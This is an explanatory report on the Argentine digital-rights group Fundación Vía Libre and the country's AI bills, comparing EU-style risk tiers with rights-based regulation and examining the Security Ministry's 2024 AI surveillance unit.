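# Fundación Vía Libre's positions on AI regulation in Argentina

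## Who is Vía Libre, and what AI rules has Argentina considered?

Fundación Vía Libre is an Argentine non-profit organisation that works on human rights where people depend on digital technology. Since 2023, members of Argentina's Congress have filed dozens of bills on artificial intelligence (AI), while the government has drawn up AI plans and begun to use AI itself. Vía Libre and its executive director, Beatriz Busaniche, have argued publicly about these bills and the government's actions. They want a law based on people's existing rights, and they object to copying the European Union's method of sorting AI systems by risk. Argentina had no general AI law when this debate began and appears to have none now.

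### The foundation

Vía Libre started in the city of Córdoba in 2000 to promote free software, meaning programs that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. An older book that the foundation co-published describes its work as spreading knowledge and sustainable development on the principles of the free software movement. On the Mozilla Data Collective's page *Fundación Vía Libre*, the foundation says it later widened its mission to economic, social, cultural, civil and political rights. It now monitors public policy, trains people and runs debates on how technology affects human rights. The case for letting users inspect the programs they run also partly supports disclosing how an algorithm decides who gets a public benefit. Zannoti, in an article on Argentine free-culture groups, calls Vía Libre a pioneer in promoting digital rights.

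Busaniche has a degree in social communication and a master's in intellectual property, and she teaches at the University of Buenos Aires and Torcuato Di Tella University, among others. Her speaker profile at the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists projects on voting technology, surveillance, data protection and AI. It also describes Vía Libre as one of the few civil society groups that publish refereed research on AI, mostly on natural language processing (how computers handle human language). Speaker profiles are favorable sources, but the claim has some support: Vía Libre offers HESEIA, a dataset on bias in Argentine Spanish sentences, through the Mozilla platform.

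Other members have spoken for the foundation on other subjects. Racioppe's *Hacia la soberanía tecnológica y digital*, for example, quotes Enrique Chaparro alongside Busaniche on free culture. On AI regulation, Busaniche is the one who speaks to the press. This makes attribution slightly difficult, because what she says in an interview is not always a formal position of the organisation she runs.

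### How a bill moves through Congress

Argentina's Congress has two chambers, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. Members of either chamber and the president can file bills. The chamber that receives a bill sends it to one or more committees, which may call experts and, if enough members agree, issue a report recommending a vote. If the full chamber approves the bill, the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber makes changes, the bill returns to the first. Once Congress passes the bill, the president can sign or veto it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

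AI bills seem most likely to stall in committee. A general AI law touches research, civil law, criminal law and the budget, so it is referred to several committees. One framework bill of May 2025 went to four. A bill that neither chamber approves lapses after about two years, and its author has to file it again. Granero's (2024) slides for a committee meeting in August 2024 list one AI bill as having already lost its parliamentary status.

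Daniel Gollan, chair of the Deputies' science and technology committee, called members to a hearing on 6 August 2024. The Cámara de Diputados' summons, *Citación a Reunión* (2024), listed expert opinion on the AI bills as the first agenda item. The business newspaper El Cronista reported in *Por qué la falta de regulaciones en Argentina puede bloquear el acceso* that the specialists who spoke agreed on the need for some legal framework. Gollan filed his own bill in May 2025, and that bill received the four referrals.

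None of this had produced a general law by July 2025, according to *Inteligencia artificial* (Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, 2025), a dossier by the library of Congress. There is less evidence for the period since then. On 25 November 2026, the journalist Sieira (2026) reported in *Diputados impulsan proyecto de "protección laboral" frente a la inteligencia artificial* that members of Congress were filing more and more AI bills. There is no sign that work in either chamber had produced a general law by December 2026.

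### What the bills would do

Most of the bills that bear on Vía Libre's argument fall into four kinds. (In the numbers below, D stands for the Chamber of Deputies and the last figure is the year.)

Victoria Morales Gorleri, a deputy from the centre-right party PRO, filed an early general framework covering AI as a whole, bill 2505-D-2023, on 8 June 2023. The stated aim of its text, *Marco legal para la regulación del desarrollo y uso de la Inteligencia* (Cámara de Diputados, 2023), is to protect human rights, privacy and security while encouraging innovation. The bill would create a supervisory authority, require risk assessments and let people ask for an explanation of how an algorithm works. In *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?*, a review for the data and gender observatory DataGénero, Glasserman Apicella (2025) welcomed those measures but found the drafting loose. The bill would "encourage"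 monitoring commissions, for instance, but she wanted an enforceable duty. It also didn't specify who would sit on the new authority, and she thought civil society had to be included.

Promotion bills aim first to build an AI industry. Silvana Giudici and eight other deputies filed one on minimum standards for promoting AI development, 4079-D-2024, on 2 August 2024. A bill with the same title followed in 2026, the Cámara de Diputados' *Presupuestos Mínimos para la Promoción del desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2026). Its first article would promote AI "within a framework of respect" for constitutional rights and human rights treaties. The Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva* focuses more narrowly on industry, using national centres for applied AI, open data for training models and public purchasing.

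Two Argentine proposals address who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Bill 7045-D-2024, filed by Pamela Calletti on 21 November 2024, would amend the consumer protection law to cover what providers must tell customers about AI and what they are liable for. A separate proposal from the Cámara de Diputados, the *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, goes beyond consumers and would create a civil liability regime for AI and algorithmic decisions. It aims to compensate victims and give operators legal certainty.

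Some bills would regulate the state's own use of AI. Danya Tavela's 2903-D-2025, of 3 June 2025, would regulate how the national administration implements AI systems. The Cámara de Diputados' bill *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) would cover the design, purchase and use of AI by the national state. It combines data protection, human supervision and algorithmic transparency. Algorithmic transparency means disclosing which automated systems are in use, for what purpose, with what data and with what results.

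Many bills fall outside these categories. Nine of those in the library's dossier deal at least partly with sexual or nude images made or spread with AI, and three with elections. Another would annul the resolution that the Security Ministry used to create its AI unit in July 2024. The bill in Sieira's report, which deputy Santiago Cafiero presented, provides for retraining workers and giving them priority for redeployment, with penalties for companies that do not comply. The government also has a bill to reform company law, which would allow automated companies run by algorithms without human staff or managers, as Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*.

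### Why the counts differ

*Marcos regulatorios de la IA* (Guilera, Pomares and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the School of Government at Torcuato Di Tella University, is the largest academic review of AI bills in Argentina. It covers 43 bills then before Congress. The researchers compared the kind of regulation each bill proposes, the conditions for AI development it addresses, and the possible impacts of AI it considers. They also looked for subjects missing from the legislative agenda.

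Other counts of the bills are much lower. Glasserman Apicella counts nine, El Cronista eighteen, and Convergencia Latina, in *AI regulation in Argentina, facing the challenge of arriving at a single* (2024), nineteen as of October 2024. Much of the gap is because the counts were made at different times and members kept filing bills. The library's July 2025 dossier lists 47 bills, thirteen in the Senate and 34 in the Chamber of Deputies, and eighteen of them have a 2025 number.

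The lists also differ in scope. Glasserman Apicella included only bills from 2023 and 2024 that would regulate, promote or give incentives to AI, which leaves out most criminal-law and election proposals. The library's list is broad enough to include a bill on delivery-platform workers and another on compulsory robotics classes. Granero's slides include a 2024 proposal on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) that is not in the library's list.

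Bills also lapse and are refiled. Morales Gorleri's framework is one of Glasserman Apicella's nine but is absent from the 2025 dossier, which covers only bills still alive. Calletti's federal AI council appears in the dossier twice, from August 2023 and March 2025. The title of an August 2024 Senate bill repeats the opening of Morales Gorleri's first article almost word for word, and a June 2024 responsible-use framework has nearly the same title as the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen Jurídico Aplicable para el Uso Responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The forty-odd bills therefore contain rather fewer distinct ideas. Their number is a fair measure of political interest but a poor one of how close Congress is to agreeing. Convergencia Latina saw two camps among the 2024 bills, one seeking to protect AI businesses and the other to protect the public.

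### What the executive did in 2023

While AI bills accumulated in Congress, the executive branch adopted three measures in 2023. They set policy, but none of them substitutes for a statute.

In Disposición 2/2023, Argentina's under-secretariat for information technology approved a set of recommendations for trustworthy AI. The Gobierno de Argentina's *Recomendaciones para una inteligencia artificial fiable* (2023) is partly a checklist for people starting a project, with questions such as whether the problem really needs AI and how humans will keep control. It suggests a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and then covers ethical questions in designing and validating data and models. The recommendations are voluntary, carry no fines, and give people harmed by a system no new legal claim.

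Resolución 161/2023 created a programme on transparency and personal data protection in the use of AI. The programme belongs to the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (AAIP), Argentina's authority for data protection and access to public information. The AAIP's legal powers come from the data protection law of 2000 and the access to information law of 2016, so the programme can direct the agency's attention to AI but cannot add duties that those laws lack, such as an obligation to assess every system before use.

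The third measure, Decisión Administrativa 750/2023, set up an interministerial table on AI, a standing forum for ministries. It can coordinate policy within the executive, but it has no authority over private companies, and a later government can stop convening it without Congress's approval.

Other binding laws still apply to AI. The civil and commercial code and the consumer protection law cover harm from an AI system as they do other harm, and the criminal code has covered computer crimes since 2008. However, the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación considers several of the most relevant laws, including the data protection law, obsolete and incomplete for regulating AI. The framework bills are meant to fill that gap, and the debate is about how to do it.

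### Risk tiers and the rights-based approach

Risk tiers are legal categories that attach heavier duties to AI systems that lawmakers judge more dangerous. The best-known law that uses them is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi, of the University of Buenos Aires, describe the EU as the first territory in the world to approve an AI law. They contrast it with Latin America, where they say the debate is fragmented and countries share no common strategy.

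The Act is usually explained as four levels. The first covers practices it bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whose makers must manage risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. The third covers systems that must be open with users, so that people using a chatbot know they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers everything else, such as spam filters, and imposes few or no specific duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of rules.

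The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for most of the rest, including many high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two high-risk dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

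Argentine legislators have closely followed the European design. Article 13 of the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana*, a 39-page framework bill, has the same four risk levels, from unacceptable to minimal or none. A new national AI agency could add systems to the high-risk list. The bill also copies the European approach to general-purpose models and would give developers of the most powerful ones 72 hours to report a serious incident.

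A rights-based approach starts with the rights people already hold and judges a particular use of AI by whether it respects them. In Argentina these include the constitutional rights to free expression, privacy and consumer protection, along with a court action that anyone can bring to protect their personal data. For software that screens job applicants, a lawyer working under risk tiers first checks whether the tool is on the high-risk list, which determines most of the employer's and the maker's duties. Under a rights-based law, the first step is to ask who could suffer discrimination or lose privacy, even if the tool is a crude scoring sheet that legislators didn't list. The usual instrument is a human rights impact assessment, a study done before a system is used to identify which rights it may harm, whose rights they are and how to avoid the harm.

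Risk-based and rights-based approaches can overlap a good deal. The sovereign AI bill names fundamental rights as its first objective and counts a serious effect on them as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. The approaches differ on whether a person's protection depends on the category a system falls into. Giandana Gigena's *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, written for the international digital-rights group Access Now, recommends that the law include human rights impact studies and leave out regulation that differs by risk level. Access Now is a separate organisation, so its guide is not evidence of what Vía Libre thinks.

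## What does Vía Libre want an AI law to do, and why not copy Europe's risk tiers?

Few of Vía Libre's known statements answer either question directly. A search found no comments by the foundation, Busaniche or another member on a named AI bill, and no text in which they explain what is wrong with risk tiers. Such texts may well exist, but for now their reported objection to the European model is unconfirmed. The detailed arguments against tiers come from other people and organisations, and Vía Libre may not share all of them.

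### What the foundation has said

Busaniche's only traceable remark is about AI in general. HOLO's *Activist Warns That AI Further Marginalizes “Minority Discourses”* (1 August 2024) carried an edited quotation in which she argued that AI repeats existing discourse because minority views carry less statistical weight than the mass of past data. She accepted that AI is useful for detecting breast cancer and forecasting the weather, but added that "in all cases an ethical filter must be applied."

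"In all cases" fits better with a check on every system than with light duties for low-tier systems, but reading it as a view on the EU AI Act would go too far. An ethical filter isn't a legal duty, and the quotation leaves open who would apply it and what would happen to a system that failed.

On 6 November 2025 another member, Emilia Echeveste, sat on a panel at a regional internet governance forum in Córdoba. The session report, LACIGF's *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual, alternativas para economías digitales sostenibles* (2025), lists her alongside a Chilean foreign ministry official and a representative of Colombia's technology industry. The panel's subject was local AI and sustainable digital economies rather than the bills in Congress.

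The foundation's general commitment to rights is better documented. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung profile of Busaniche describes an approach based on human rights, regulation and public awareness, which fits the mission stated on the foundation's Mozilla Data Collective page. This is good evidence that Vía Libre would make rights the starting point of an AI law. The duties it would add and the authority it would trust to enforce them have to be inferred from existing law and from proposals by others who also start from rights.

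### What existing law covers, and what a new law would add

Argentine law already contains most of the rights such a law would protect. The constitution protects privacy, consumers and workers, and since 1994 it has given the main human rights treaties constitutional rank. A 1988 statute lets victims of discrimination ask a court to stop it and award damages. Labour law also bars discrimination at work.

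Argentina's data protection law of 2000 comes closest to regulating AI. Article 20 forbids courts and public bodies from judging a person's conduct solely on a computer-generated profile, and voids any decision that does so. The law's duties on transparency and data quality also apply to companies that use generative AI, according to JURIST's *Why Argentina’s Pioneering Privacy Law Is Now Playing Defense Against AI* (2025).

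However, Article 20 doesn't cover a private employer who lets software reject applicants. Most remedies depend on somebody noticing the harm and going to court, and a rejected applicant may never learn that a program scored her. Even if she does, JURIST points out, a complex model can be too opaque for her to exercise her right to correct the data. No general statute requires the employer to check the program for discrimination before using it. In an April dossier, the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2025) called for unified, updated regulation that would guarantee the rights in the constitution and the treaties.

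*Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, Giandana Gigena's Access Now guide, has the fullest list of new duties. Anyone deploying any type of AI system would first have to conduct a human rights impact study, and the study would be repeated throughout the system's life. People from the group that will use the system or be affected by it would take part. The law would ban any system that poses an excessive or disproportionate risk to fundamental rights.

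After deployment, people could demand an explanation of a result. Providers would be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even when they weren't at fault, and Giandana Gigena recommends requiring them to carry insurance. He also wants Latin American states to reform data protection before they legislate on AI, partly because a modern data law would bring an independent authority with its own budget. For Argentina, that would presumably mean a stronger AAIP.

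At least one Argentine bill takes a similar approach. The Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de evaluación de impacto algorítmico* would require an impact assessment for every automated decision system that affects fundamental rights, in both the public and private sectors. Vía Libre does not appear to have endorsed this bill or Access Now's list.

### The case against tiers

Giandana Gigena argues that legislators who set duties by level of risk are trying to balance a technology's benefits against its dangers, and so treat the protection of rights as something to weigh against innovation. He objects that guarantees of fundamental rights should not be traded off in this way. He concludes that the mere possibility of infringing a right is reason enough not to deploy a system, however innovative.

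That conclusion is too strong. Almost any program that handles personal data, including one that books hospital appointments, could infringe somebody's privacy. Human rights law itself allows the state to limit many rights if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Giandana Gigena's own recommendations are also milder than his principle. He would ban only excessive or disproportionate risks, and his public register would list "high-risk" systems, so somebody would first have to decide which systems qualify. A more defensible version would accept that weighing is unavoidable but object to doing it for a whole category of systems before anyone has looked at the people a particular system will affect.

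His complaint about exceptions is harder to answer. He warns that tiered laws tend to let the state use high-risk or even prohibited systems for national security or migration control. The EU AI Act does exclude systems used only for national security, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public places in certain cases. People facing the police or a border guard have the most to lose from an error and often the least chance of challenging it. But a rights-based law could contain the same exceptions, so his complaint is an argument against particular clauses more than against tiers.

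CELE, a research centre on free expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, made a more cautious criticism in its report of 18 June 2025, which mapped international, regional and national AI rules. It found a settled trend towards risk-based rules that mention human rights but usually treat them as secondary. It expects the first binding laws of this kind to decisively influence later ones. If so, Argentina could adopt risk tiers largely because Europe legislated first.

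The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, gives a more favourable account in *AI Regulation in Latin America*. It also found a strong preference for risk-based rules applied in advance, but it found that the region's bills focus heavily on fundamental rights. The accounts may differ partly because they draw on different parts of the bills. The Argentine entry in the Forum's *Comparative Table* (2025) has five guiding principles, four risk levels and no explicit AI-related rights for individuals. A bill like that can affirm human rights in its first article without giving people any new rights they can claim.

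Risk tiers also create a conflict of interest when companies classify their own systems, because they have an obvious reason to choose a lower tier. When Chile's government presented its own four-tier bill in May 2024, Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reported that each company would classify its own systems from an official list, with no certification before sale. The EU AI Act has a milder form of this problem. The maker of a product on the high-risk list can sometimes conclude that the product poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and can't do this if the system profiles people.

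A tiered law also has difficulty with harms from lower-tier systems, and Busaniche's remark about minority discourse is a good test case. A chatbot that steadily favours majority views may do little measurable harm to any one user, but millions of small effects add up. Under a tiered law, an ordinary chatbot's main obligation is to disclose that it is a machine. A human rights impact assessment might also miss the harm, since an assessor looks for identifiable people and a right that the system puts at risk. Europe's separate rules for general-purpose models are arguably better suited to dealing with it.

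### A benefits system under two kinds of law

Suppose a national agency pays a child benefit to a million families and buys software to score them for likely fraud. The agency suspends payment to any family above a set score. This hypothetical example shows what each kind of law would require the agency to do.

Bill 6156-D-2024, the Cámara de Diputados' *Marco regulatoria de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), defines AI as any simulation of human intelligence by machines. A model trained on past fraud cases would surely count, but if the software only adds up points from a fixed table, the agency could argue that it isn't AI and that the law doesn't apply. Giandana Gigena warns about this loophole, and the algorithmic impact assessment bill seems to close it by covering automated decisions of any kind.

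If the software counts as AI, it enters a national register. An undated bill with the same title and opening, the Cámara de Diputados' *Marco regulatoria de la inteligencia artificial*, is probably the 2026 refiling of 6156-D-2024. It would require the authority to assess a system's impact before anyone sells or operates it, and then has an article on risk categories. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a bill, 0664-D-2026, which also combines a register with risk-based oversight. The Argentine bill in the Future of Privacy Forum's table also appears to be a version of this text, and it applies the assessment to every system, whatever its tier.

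The authority would probably rate the fraud software as high-risk, because the EU AI Act does so for systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits. The European law requires risk management, documentation, data of a minimum quality and a log of the system's activity for high-risk systems, as Suarez Puga explains in *¿Regular Para Innovar?* (2026). If Argentina imposed similar duties on its own high-risk tier, the company that made the software would have to do most of the work.

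Bill 2130-D-2025 would usefully require full traceability of the data, the training and the decisions (Cámara de Diputados, 2025), so the agency should be able to reconstruct why it suspended a particular family. The bill's risk-management duty varies with each actor's role, context and capacity to act, which is more flexible than a fixed list of risk levels.

If 2% of the million families commit fraud, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it would flag 16,000 of the 20,000 fraudulent families and 49,000 of the 980,000 honest ones. It would be right about roughly 95% of all families, which would look respectable in a technical file, but about three quarters of the families that lose their benefit would have done nothing wrong.

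A human rights impact assessment begins with those families. The assessor first identifies which rights are at stake, here social security, equality, due process and the rights of the child. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a method proposed for this kind of work, includes a table that matches broad principles to particular rights so that assessors don't overlook any. The assessor then works out who is likely to be among the 49,000. Families with irregular earnings or frequent changes of address might well trigger the score more often, and the assessor would need to talk to some of them as well as check the error rates.

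The agency would then assess severity, meaning how many people the harm reaches, how serious it is and whether it can be undone. If a family misses meals because its payments stop for three months, back pay doesn't undo that harm. The agency might respond by having a caseworker review any file the score flags, and by continuing to pay until the caseworker decides. If that still left too many honest families under suspicion, the agency should drop the software. Under Giandana Gigena's proposal, it would have to repeat the study once the system was running.

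The tiered bill would require the maker to show that the product is well built and documented, while the rights-based law would require the agency to justify what it does with the product. The contrast is partly one of emphasis, since a careful risk manager could also find the problem of the 49,000. Bill 6156-D-2024 is a hybrid if its assessment covers every system, and its effect would depend heavily on what the assessor had to measure. The 2026 responsible-use bill from the Cámara de Diputados defines an AI impact assessment by the effects on human rights and constitutional guarantees, which would bring it close to a rights-based law.

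An assessment also has a weakness, because the agency would be evaluating software it has already bought, after promising savings. Unless outsiders can read the study and a court or regulator can act on it, the agency may ignore it. Article 20 of the data protection law might protect a suspended family better than either new law, because it could void a suspension based on the score alone.

### Granero's objection

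Horacio Granero also told deputies not to follow Europe, but for largely different reasons from Access Now's. In *¿Qué dudas nos plantea la regulación de la inteligencia artificial?*, Granero (2024) argued that Argentina already regulates risk through article 1757 of its civil and commercial code, which imposes strict liability for activities that are risky by nature, because of the means used or because of the circumstances. A judge decides case by case whether an activity qualifies. Granero thought European-style penalties would discourage investment, and he preferred soft law, such as codes of conduct and voluntary certification, overseen by a body outside the state, such as an NGO.

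Granero is an emeritus law professor and president of the company Albremática, where he also leads the AI department. This gives him a commercial interest in light rules, though it doesn't make him wrong. His paper is a weaker guide to the European model because it confuses the Council of Europe's AI treaty with the EU AI Act, a separate instrument from a different body.

The point about article 1757 is serious, because the article rules out official authorisation as a defence. A company couldn't escape liability by showing that a regulator had approved its system. The code also lets people ask a judge to prevent foreseeable harm. But its liability rules don't apply to the state, which has its own liability statute, so article 1757 wouldn't help the families in the example if they sued the agency. Against a private company, it would help only people able to sue, and mainly after the damage.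 Granero himself concedes that soft law is imperfect, because it isn't immediately enforceable and lacks accountability.

Granero and Giandana Gigena both favour strict liability and reject the European tiers, yet they would write nearly opposite laws. One would require studies before any system runs, while the other would leave most of the field to voluntary standards. Since people who reject the tiers can differ this much on what should replace them, there is one more reason not to guess Vía Libre's position from those of its allies.

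### Replies in defence of tiers

The European law protects rights more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It bans some uses of AI outright, and article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems, once those rules apply. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The benefits agency would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer with hiring software would not, although the software counts as high-risk. Smart (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, describes the Act's method of classifying risk as rights-based.

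South Korea offers some support for this reply, because a human rights body in its AI debate regarded tiers and impact assessments as parts of the same law. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), the country's National Human Rights Commission asked in July 2023 for an AI bill closer to the European one, with more systems on the high-risk list, power to suspend them, stronger remedies and human rights impact assessments. Those who complained that the bill copied Europe were mostly defending the Korean technology industry.

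Tiers also help a regulator that can't inspect everything. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, made the point by contrasting an algorithm meant to influence people's emotions with one that recommends music. If both need a full study, the regulator has less time for systems such as benefit fraud scores because it is studying music recommenders. This is probably the best argument for tiers in a country with a small state budget for AI oversight, and it is also an argument against Access Now's demand for a study of every system. The assurance framework that supplied the table of rights also sorts projects by risk, but it does so through a preliminary analysis of the actual project and its setting, so that riskier projects get more scrutiny.

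The Argentine tiered bill would save the regulator much less work. If the authority has to assess every system before sale, the tiers reduce the duties that follow but not the number of initial assessments. In the version the Future of Privacy Forum describes, the executive would later choose an authority that would report to the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, which the government abolished in December 2023. A rights-based law would also need a capable authority, so doubts about Argentina's institutions count against both designs, and more heavily against whichever gives the regulator more cases to review.

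The last reply concerns trade. El Cronista reported that Fernando Schapasnik, a computer scientist at the Fundación Sadosky, told deputies at the August 2024 hearing that there would be no AI exports without rules. His case rested on data protection, however. The European Commission recognises Argentina's data law as adequate, which lets personal data flow from the EU without extra safeguards. This recognition does not depend on risk tiers. The Commission renewed it in January 2024, citing the AAIP's independence and a pending reform of the law in Argentina's favour.

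Copying the tiers might still spare exporters from preparing two sets of documents, since a firm that sells an AI system in the EU must meet the European rules wherever it is based. For software exports, updating the data protection law seems more urgent, and that is also where Access Now wants legislators to start.

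## What does Vía Libre demand when the state itself uses AI?

Vía Libre wants the state to disclose what an AI system is for, what data it uses and who checks it. It also wants a ban on predictive AI in counter-terrorism. These demands are easier to document than its views on the bills in Congress because it has signed two long texts about the state's own AI: an information request to the Security Ministry in August 2024 and a submission to a United Nations expert in August 2025. Other organisations signed both, so the texts show what Vía Libre supports but not who wrote each argument. Both discuss the security AI unit, the subject of Busaniche's most specific criticism.

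### What the minister authorised

Patricia Bullrich, then security minister, signed the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024) on 26 July, and the official gazette published it three days later. The resolution placed the unit inside the ministry's cybercrime directorate. The cybercrime director heads the unit, and the federal police and security forces appoint its other members.

Article 4 lists eleven functions. The unit may patrol open social networks, apps, websites and the dark web to investigate crimes and detect serious security risks, and analyse social media activity to foresee disturbances. It may use facial recognition to examine live security-camera footage for suspicious behaviour or wanted people. (The official text misprints *facial* as *fácil*, "easy".) It may also run machine-learning algorithms on old crime data to predict future crimes, build profiles of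 suspects from large volumes of data, and patrol with drones. The list also includes bomb disposal by robot and malware detection, which few people would object to.

The resolution sets few limits on the unit. The unit must follow the ministry's own May 2024 guidelines on cyber-patrolling, and the clause on patrolling the internet refers to the constitution and existing law. The resolution provides for no outside oversight and no impact assessment.

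Bullrich created the unit under powers that the law on ministries gives her, so Congress never voted on it. A minister can organise her own ministry this way, but she can't give the police powers that a statute denies them. Deputy Oscar Agost Carreño argued that Congress should debate the use of AI in security, according to El Cronista's *Nuevo cruce del Gobierno con sus aliados por el uso de IA* (2024).

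The ministry justified the unit mainly by naming the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Israel, France, Singapore and India as pioneers, and argued that AI could help Argentina's forces respond faster and more accurately. It cited no results from those countries, which place very different legal limits on the police.

Santiago González Bellengeri, the cybercrime director, gave a fuller defence in La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich*. He compared cyber-patrolling to an officer walking the streets. He said analysts would look for crimes rather than people. If they found a post offering drugs, they would report it to the courts, and they would not seek personal data without a court order. They would also read posts in context, so that an angry outburst didn't count as a threat. He gave these assurances while acknowledging that the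 ministry had not yet chosen the software or the analysts.

### Busaniche's objections

Busaniche told La Nación that the government should stop promoting security policies that are disproportionate and outside all logic and legality. In human rights law, a measure is proportionate if it restricts rights no more than its aim requires. González Bellengeri named human trafficking and drugs as the main targets, but the resolution also covers "disturbances", and the unit would have to scan a great many innocent posts to find any of these. This is probably the best argument for Busaniche's claim, though she didn't spell it out in the interview.

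She made a more specific legal objection in Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina goes Minority Report with new AI security unit*, calling cyber-patrolling illegal surveillance because Argentine law forbids intelligence work on citizens without a warrant. In January 2025, CLACSO's *Social surveillance and cyber-patrolling in Argentina are generating concern among social organizations* quoted her as linking cyber-patrolling directly to criminal intelligence. The ministry would reply that reading public posts isn't intelligence work. Javier Pallero, an internet policy analyst, answered that argument in La Nación by asking readers to imagine a police officer listening at every café table.

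Busaniche said that such measures undermine free expression and the right not to be bothered for one's opinions. Pallero made the more specific claim that surveillance inhibits people from speaking.

She also said that AI surveillance conflicts with any principle of transparency for criminal investigations and the security forces. If she means that no such system could be transparent, the claim is too broad, since a police force could publish its contracts and error rates. It is more convincing as a criticism of how governments usually buy and run these systems.

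In her 2024 remarks to the Buenos Aires Herald, she did not clearly say whether crime prediction works. When she said "they are selling snake oil", she was complaining that people sell very different technologies under the label of AI. The explicit doubt about accurate crime prediction in that article came from Matías Grinberg, an AI engineer.

Vía Libre took up the stronger claim a year later, in a joint submission with the human rights organisation CELS and the regional group Derechos Digitales to the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism. The *Aporte conjunto* (CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre, 2025) argues that predictive AI projects a group's tendencies onto an individual, and that people easily mistake its output for a forecast when it is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

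For example, suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 thefts a month, but the police patrol the first twice as heavily and so record 40 thefts there and 20 in the second. A program trained on those records rates the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. If commanders assign patrols by that rating, next month's records will seem to confirm it, although the rating reflects only the difference in patrols.

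The three organisations conclude that the state should not use predictive AI against terrorism where human rights are at stake, with a possible exception for tracing terrorist funding. They also ask for an indefinite moratorium on all AI in counter-terrorism until governments end the secrecy around it and strengthen the relevant laws. The moratorium would not cover ordinary policing. They are more careful about cyber-patrolling than Busaniche was in 2024, and accept that police may monitor open sources with a court order or a well-founded suspicion of terrorism.

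The submission also confirms that Vía Libre objects to copying the EU AI Act, a point Busaniche's interviews leave unclear. The signatories criticise Latin American bills that imitate the Act's risk-based approach, because its exceptions would let police identify people remotely by their faces or bodies.

### What Amnesty found two years later

The best later evidence is Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (August 2026), which covers December 2023 to December 2025. The researchers examined the new security rules and eleven purchases, five by the national government and six by the city of Buenos Aires. They filed four information requests, mapped the cameras around Congress with local groups, and interviewed 21 city residents. Amnesty's Argentine section had co-signed the 2024 information request with Vía Libre, so Amnesty was hardly a neutral observer, but anyone can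 check the contracts and official replies the report relies on.

The national purchases came to at least 1.2 million US dollars, roughly three quarters of it for drones and their ground stations. The ministry also paid $239,013 for Maltego, a platform that gathers and links data from social media and other open sources, and $33,500 for a one-year licence for Clearview AI. Clearview sells facial recognition based on more than 70 billion images collected from the internet, and several European data protection authorities have fined it. The directorate that houses the AI unit took part in both software purchases.

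What the unit itself does is much less clear. In June 2025, eleven months after the unit was created, the ministry told Amnesty that it was still drafting the unit's rules. In February 2026 the ministry replied that four of the five federal forces had no active systems or records relating to the unit. The unit may barely operate, while the directorate it belongs to buys the tools.

The ministry explained one use of AI, saying that Federal Police specialists run facial recognition after the event on evidence from court investigations and treat a match only as an indication. It declined to answer other questions about facial recognition, citing national security, and questions about social media monitoring, citing the confidentiality of intelligence work. Neither the national nor the city government had responded to Amnesty's findings by the time of publication.

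Busaniche's warning about transparency has held up best. Two years after the resolution, outsiders still didn't know which systems the unit ran, if any, or under what rules. The drones show why this matters. In September 2025 Bullrich said they were for criminal investigations, not demonstrations, but television footage from March 2025 shows federal police flying one over a protest at Congress. In a February 2026 police video filmed at a demonstration, officers explain that the drones' zoom helps with later facial recognition.

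The claim about speech has weaker support. All 21 interviewees believed that the authorities had watched them or knew who they were, and several had changed how they protested or posted online. Two migrants had stopped going to protests for fear of losing their immigration status. But the researchers chose people from groups likely to feel watched, such as journalists and activists, so the interviews can't show how common the effect is. They also don't isolate the effect of the AI unit, since some interviewees blamed online harassment and one media worker feared tear gas and beatings more than surveillance.

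Whether the unit is disproportionate depends partly on what it does, which remains unknown. Amnesty argues that mass monitoring of social media is disproportionate by definition, since police could investigate particular suspects under a court order. The 2024 claim of illegality has become harder to sustain because in June 2025 the government issued a decree that lets the Federal Police patrol open social networks without a judge's permission. The dispute is now about whether that decree is constitutional.

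The claim that crime prediction doesn't work has not been tested in Argentina. Amnesty found no details of any purchase of a prediction system there, and its evidence of bias comes mostly from abroad, including research on at least 33 police forces in the United Kingdom.

### What transparency would require

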